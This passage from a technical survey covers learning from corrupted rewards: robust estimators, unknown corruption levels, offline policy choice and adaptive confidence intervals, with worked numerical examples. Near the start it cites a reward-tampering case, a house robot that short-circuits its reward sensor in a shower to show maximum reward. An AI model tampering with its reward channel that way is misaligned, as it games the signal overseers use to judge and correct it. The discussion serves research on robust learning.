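| One | 1% | 1.01 |
| Three, corrupted independently | 0.030% | 0.17 |
| Five, corrupted independently | 0.001% | 0.03 |
| Three, with a 0.1% chance of corruption shared by all | 0.124% | 0.35 |
| Three, always corrupted together | 1% | 1.01 |

In the fourth row, each reading is still false 1% of the time, but about a tenth of the corruption is shared, which doubles the error.

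Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give an example of shared corruption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. A house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Reading the sensor again gives the same wrong number. The paper proves that if every reward function and every such distortion is possible, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst policy. Like Maity and Mitra's proof, this one uses two environments that look the same. One has reward R(s) in each state, and the other has reward 1−R(s) with a distortion that hides the difference. To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They also show that evidence about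 a state gathered from other states can sometimes remove the problem completely.

Corruption shared between different payments can help the learner. Suppose 1% of sources report only false records, the rest are clean, and the learner knows which records came from which source. It can then average 100 payments from each source. A clean average has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, so the value error falls from 1.01 to 0.10. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) lists earlier results of this kind for estimating whole distributions, in which the corruption error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

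Even a dishonest source can be useful if it is consistent. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) trains a program on preferences from several experts, one of them an adversary. The program learned to invert the adversary's answers when they were always reversed, and gave them little weight when they were reversed only a quarter or half of the time. Over 200 runs per setting, a stabilised version of the method reached the correct choice every time, while the standard version did so in about 16% to 39% of runs.

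### A fixed number of false rewards

If the adversary can corrupt only C rewards in total, the corruption fraction C/T vanishes as the number of records T grows. The corruption error in the mean reward is of order ρ√(C/T), the same order as the sampling error from T/C clean records. With C = 100, a million records therefore give about the same accuracy as 10,000 clean ones, and the value error is of order 0.1. A hundred million records reduce it to order 0.01.

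The error shrinks more slowly for rarely visited states. If a state supplies 1,000 of the million records and the adversary uses all 100 corruptions there, 10% of that state's rewards are false. That fraction still falls to zero as long as the process keeps returning to the state.

A fixed C is a reasonable assumption for an intruder who had access for one night, but not for a sensor that fails once in every hundred readings.

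### When nobody knows ε

Robust-TD and the trimmed mean in Maity and Mitra's Q-learning algorithm both take ε as an input. In practice the learner may have only an upper limit β on ε. The guarantee for β is still valid, because an adversary allowed to corrupt a fraction β can draw some of its corrupted rewards from the clean distribution, but it is looser. If β = 0.04 and the true ε is 0.01, the guaranteed limit on the value error is 2.1 instead of 1.01. If β is below the true ε, the guarantee no longer applies.

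Actual performance may depend less on β than the guarantees do. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20% and ran several estimators with assumed levels from 1% to 46%. Most performed nearly the same across this range, and one got worse when the assumed level was too low.

Jain and colleagues show that an estimator that doesn't know ε can do almost as well as one that does. The learner runs a robust algorithm several times, each time assuming a different corruption level β. Each run gives an estimate and an error limit f(β), which together form an interval. The learner starts with the largest β and moves down for as long as all the intervals so far have a point in common, then picks a point that those intervals share.

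For example, take f(β) = √β and suppose the true mean is 0 and ε = 0.01:

| Assumed β | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.0025 | 2.00 | 1.95 to 2.05 |

The first three intervals share the range from −0.05 to 0.10, and the fourth does not overlap it. The learner picks a point in this range. Both that point and the true mean lie in the interval for β = 0.01, so they are at most 2f(ε) = 0.2 apart. In general, the method at most doubles the error limit for the true ε, plus a small loss because the list of levels is finite. Jain and colleagues prove that no method of combining the estimates guarantees a factor below two.

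The method needs to know f, and here f depends on ρ. Jain and colleagues show that an error of order σ√ε, where σ is the true standard deviation, is impossible if neither ε nor the variance has a known limit. For example, suppose 90% of the records show 0 and 10% show 21. The machine might always pay 0, with the 21s being false, so that σ = 0, or all the records might be genuine, so that ε = 0. The error should be zero in both cases, but no single estimate can achieve this because the mean is 0 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

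### Corruption that leaves no trace

The learner might hope to test whether anyone has tampered with the records. Maity and Mitra's two-process example rules out a reliable test. In both processes the records show +ρ/√ε and −ρ/√ε with probability ε/2 each, and 0 otherwise. Their mean is 0 and their variance is

(ρ²/ε) · ε = ρ².

This is the largest variance allowed for clean rewards, so a third machine could produce the same records without an adversary. The records fit all three possible values, 0.253, −0.253 and 0, equally well. Maity and Mitra don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their construction.

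Detecting the corruption would not be enough. In the sharper pair of machines, the variance of the records is slightly more than 2ρ², so a learner with enough data can be sure that some rewards are false, but it still can't tell whether the adversary is hiding positive or negative payments. The unavoidable error is four times as large as in the original pair.

### Choosing a policy from a fixed dataset

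Zhang and colleagues study a learner that must choose a policy and cannot collect more data. They prove that without full coverage of the state-action space, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted datasets if it doesn't know which kind it has.

Their proof uses two options. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records. Option 1 supplies 100 of them, and all 100 show a reward of 1. Option 2 supplies the other 9,900, with an average reward of 0.5. There are two explanations:

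- The data are clean, and option 1 really does pay 1 every time.
- Option 1 always pays 0, and an adversary allowed to falsify 1% of the data changed all 100 of its records.

An algorithm whose loss goes to zero on every clean dataset as the data grow must choose option 1. If the second explanation is true, it loses 1/2 per choice. In the formal theorem, the number of records for each option is random, so the adversary doesn't always have enough corruptions to do this, and the loss is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. The theorem holds for every ε up to 1/2.

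A learner who knew that ε was 0.01 could protect itself by distrusting any option with so few records and choosing option 2. But it would lose 0.5 by doing this if the data were clean. Option 2 has plenty of data, so the missing information is the value of ε.

With full coverage, Zhang and colleagues have an algorithm that does not need ε, if the robust regression method it uses doesn't either. Its error bound grows with ε divided by the coverage. Both are about 1% in this example, so the bound would be too weak to be useful, and the two results are consistent. The proof also relies on strong contamination, because under Huber contamination only about one of option 1's 100 records would be false. A learner who could still experiment would also avoid the error by trying both options equally often.

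### An accurate estimate without a valid error bar

In the example of Jain and colleagues' method, the estimate is within 0.2 of the truth, but the learner cannot report that figure because it doesn't know that ε is 0.01. If ε were 0.04, the third interval could be wrong and overlap the others by chance.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, measure how much this ignorance costs. They consider normal rewards with variance 1 under Huber contamination, and look for an interval that contains the true mean with, say, 95% probability for every ε up to 5%. If ε is known, the best length is of order

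1/√n + ε.

If it is unknown, the best length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The second formula applies even when every record is clean. To halve the length in that case, the learner must raise n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10¹⁶.

A machine with a slightly different mean, together with a 5% adversary, can produce data that look almost exactly like clean data. The difference shows only among very large payments, which are too rare to appear in most samples. In Luo and Gao's construction, the usual 95% interval for a million clean records extends 0.002 to each side of the average, while an interval that also allows for 5% corruption must usually extend at least 0.0096 from the true mean. With ten billion records, the first figure falls to 0.00002 but the second only to about 0.0075.

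The interval Luo and Gao propose has the optimal order, but its constants are large. On a million clean records, it would be about 0.9 wide. An interval around the median that assumes 5% corruption would be about 0.14 wide, so Luo and Gao's interval has no advantage at this sample size.

Heavier tails remove even the slow improvement. For Laplace rewards, whose density falls as e^(−|x|) on both sides of the mean, a 5% adversary can make a machine with mean 0.05 look exactly like a clean machine with mean 0, so no amount of clean data can shorten the interval below a fixed length. The same is true of normal rewards if the learner knows their standard deviation only to within a factor of two, or if the adversary can delete rewards as well as add them. But knowing ε to within a factor of two restores the short interval even when the standard deviation is unknown. If ε is known to be at most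 1/√n, not knowing its exact value lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor.

Maity and Mitra's setting has the same difficulty, since the learner knows only a limit on the variance. Suppose the rewards are normal with variance 1 and none are corrupted, but the learner must allow for 1% corruption. By Horowitz and Manski's method, the records are compatible with values up to 0.27 above or below the true value. A valid interval must extend at least that far to each side, even with unlimited data, although the estimate can converge to the true value.

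Trusted rewards give an error bar that doesn't depend on ε. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of 10,000 trusted rewards is within 0.045 of the true mean with probability at least 95%, so the estimated value is within 0.45 of the true value. With 100,000 rewards, the error bar on the value shrinks to 0.14.
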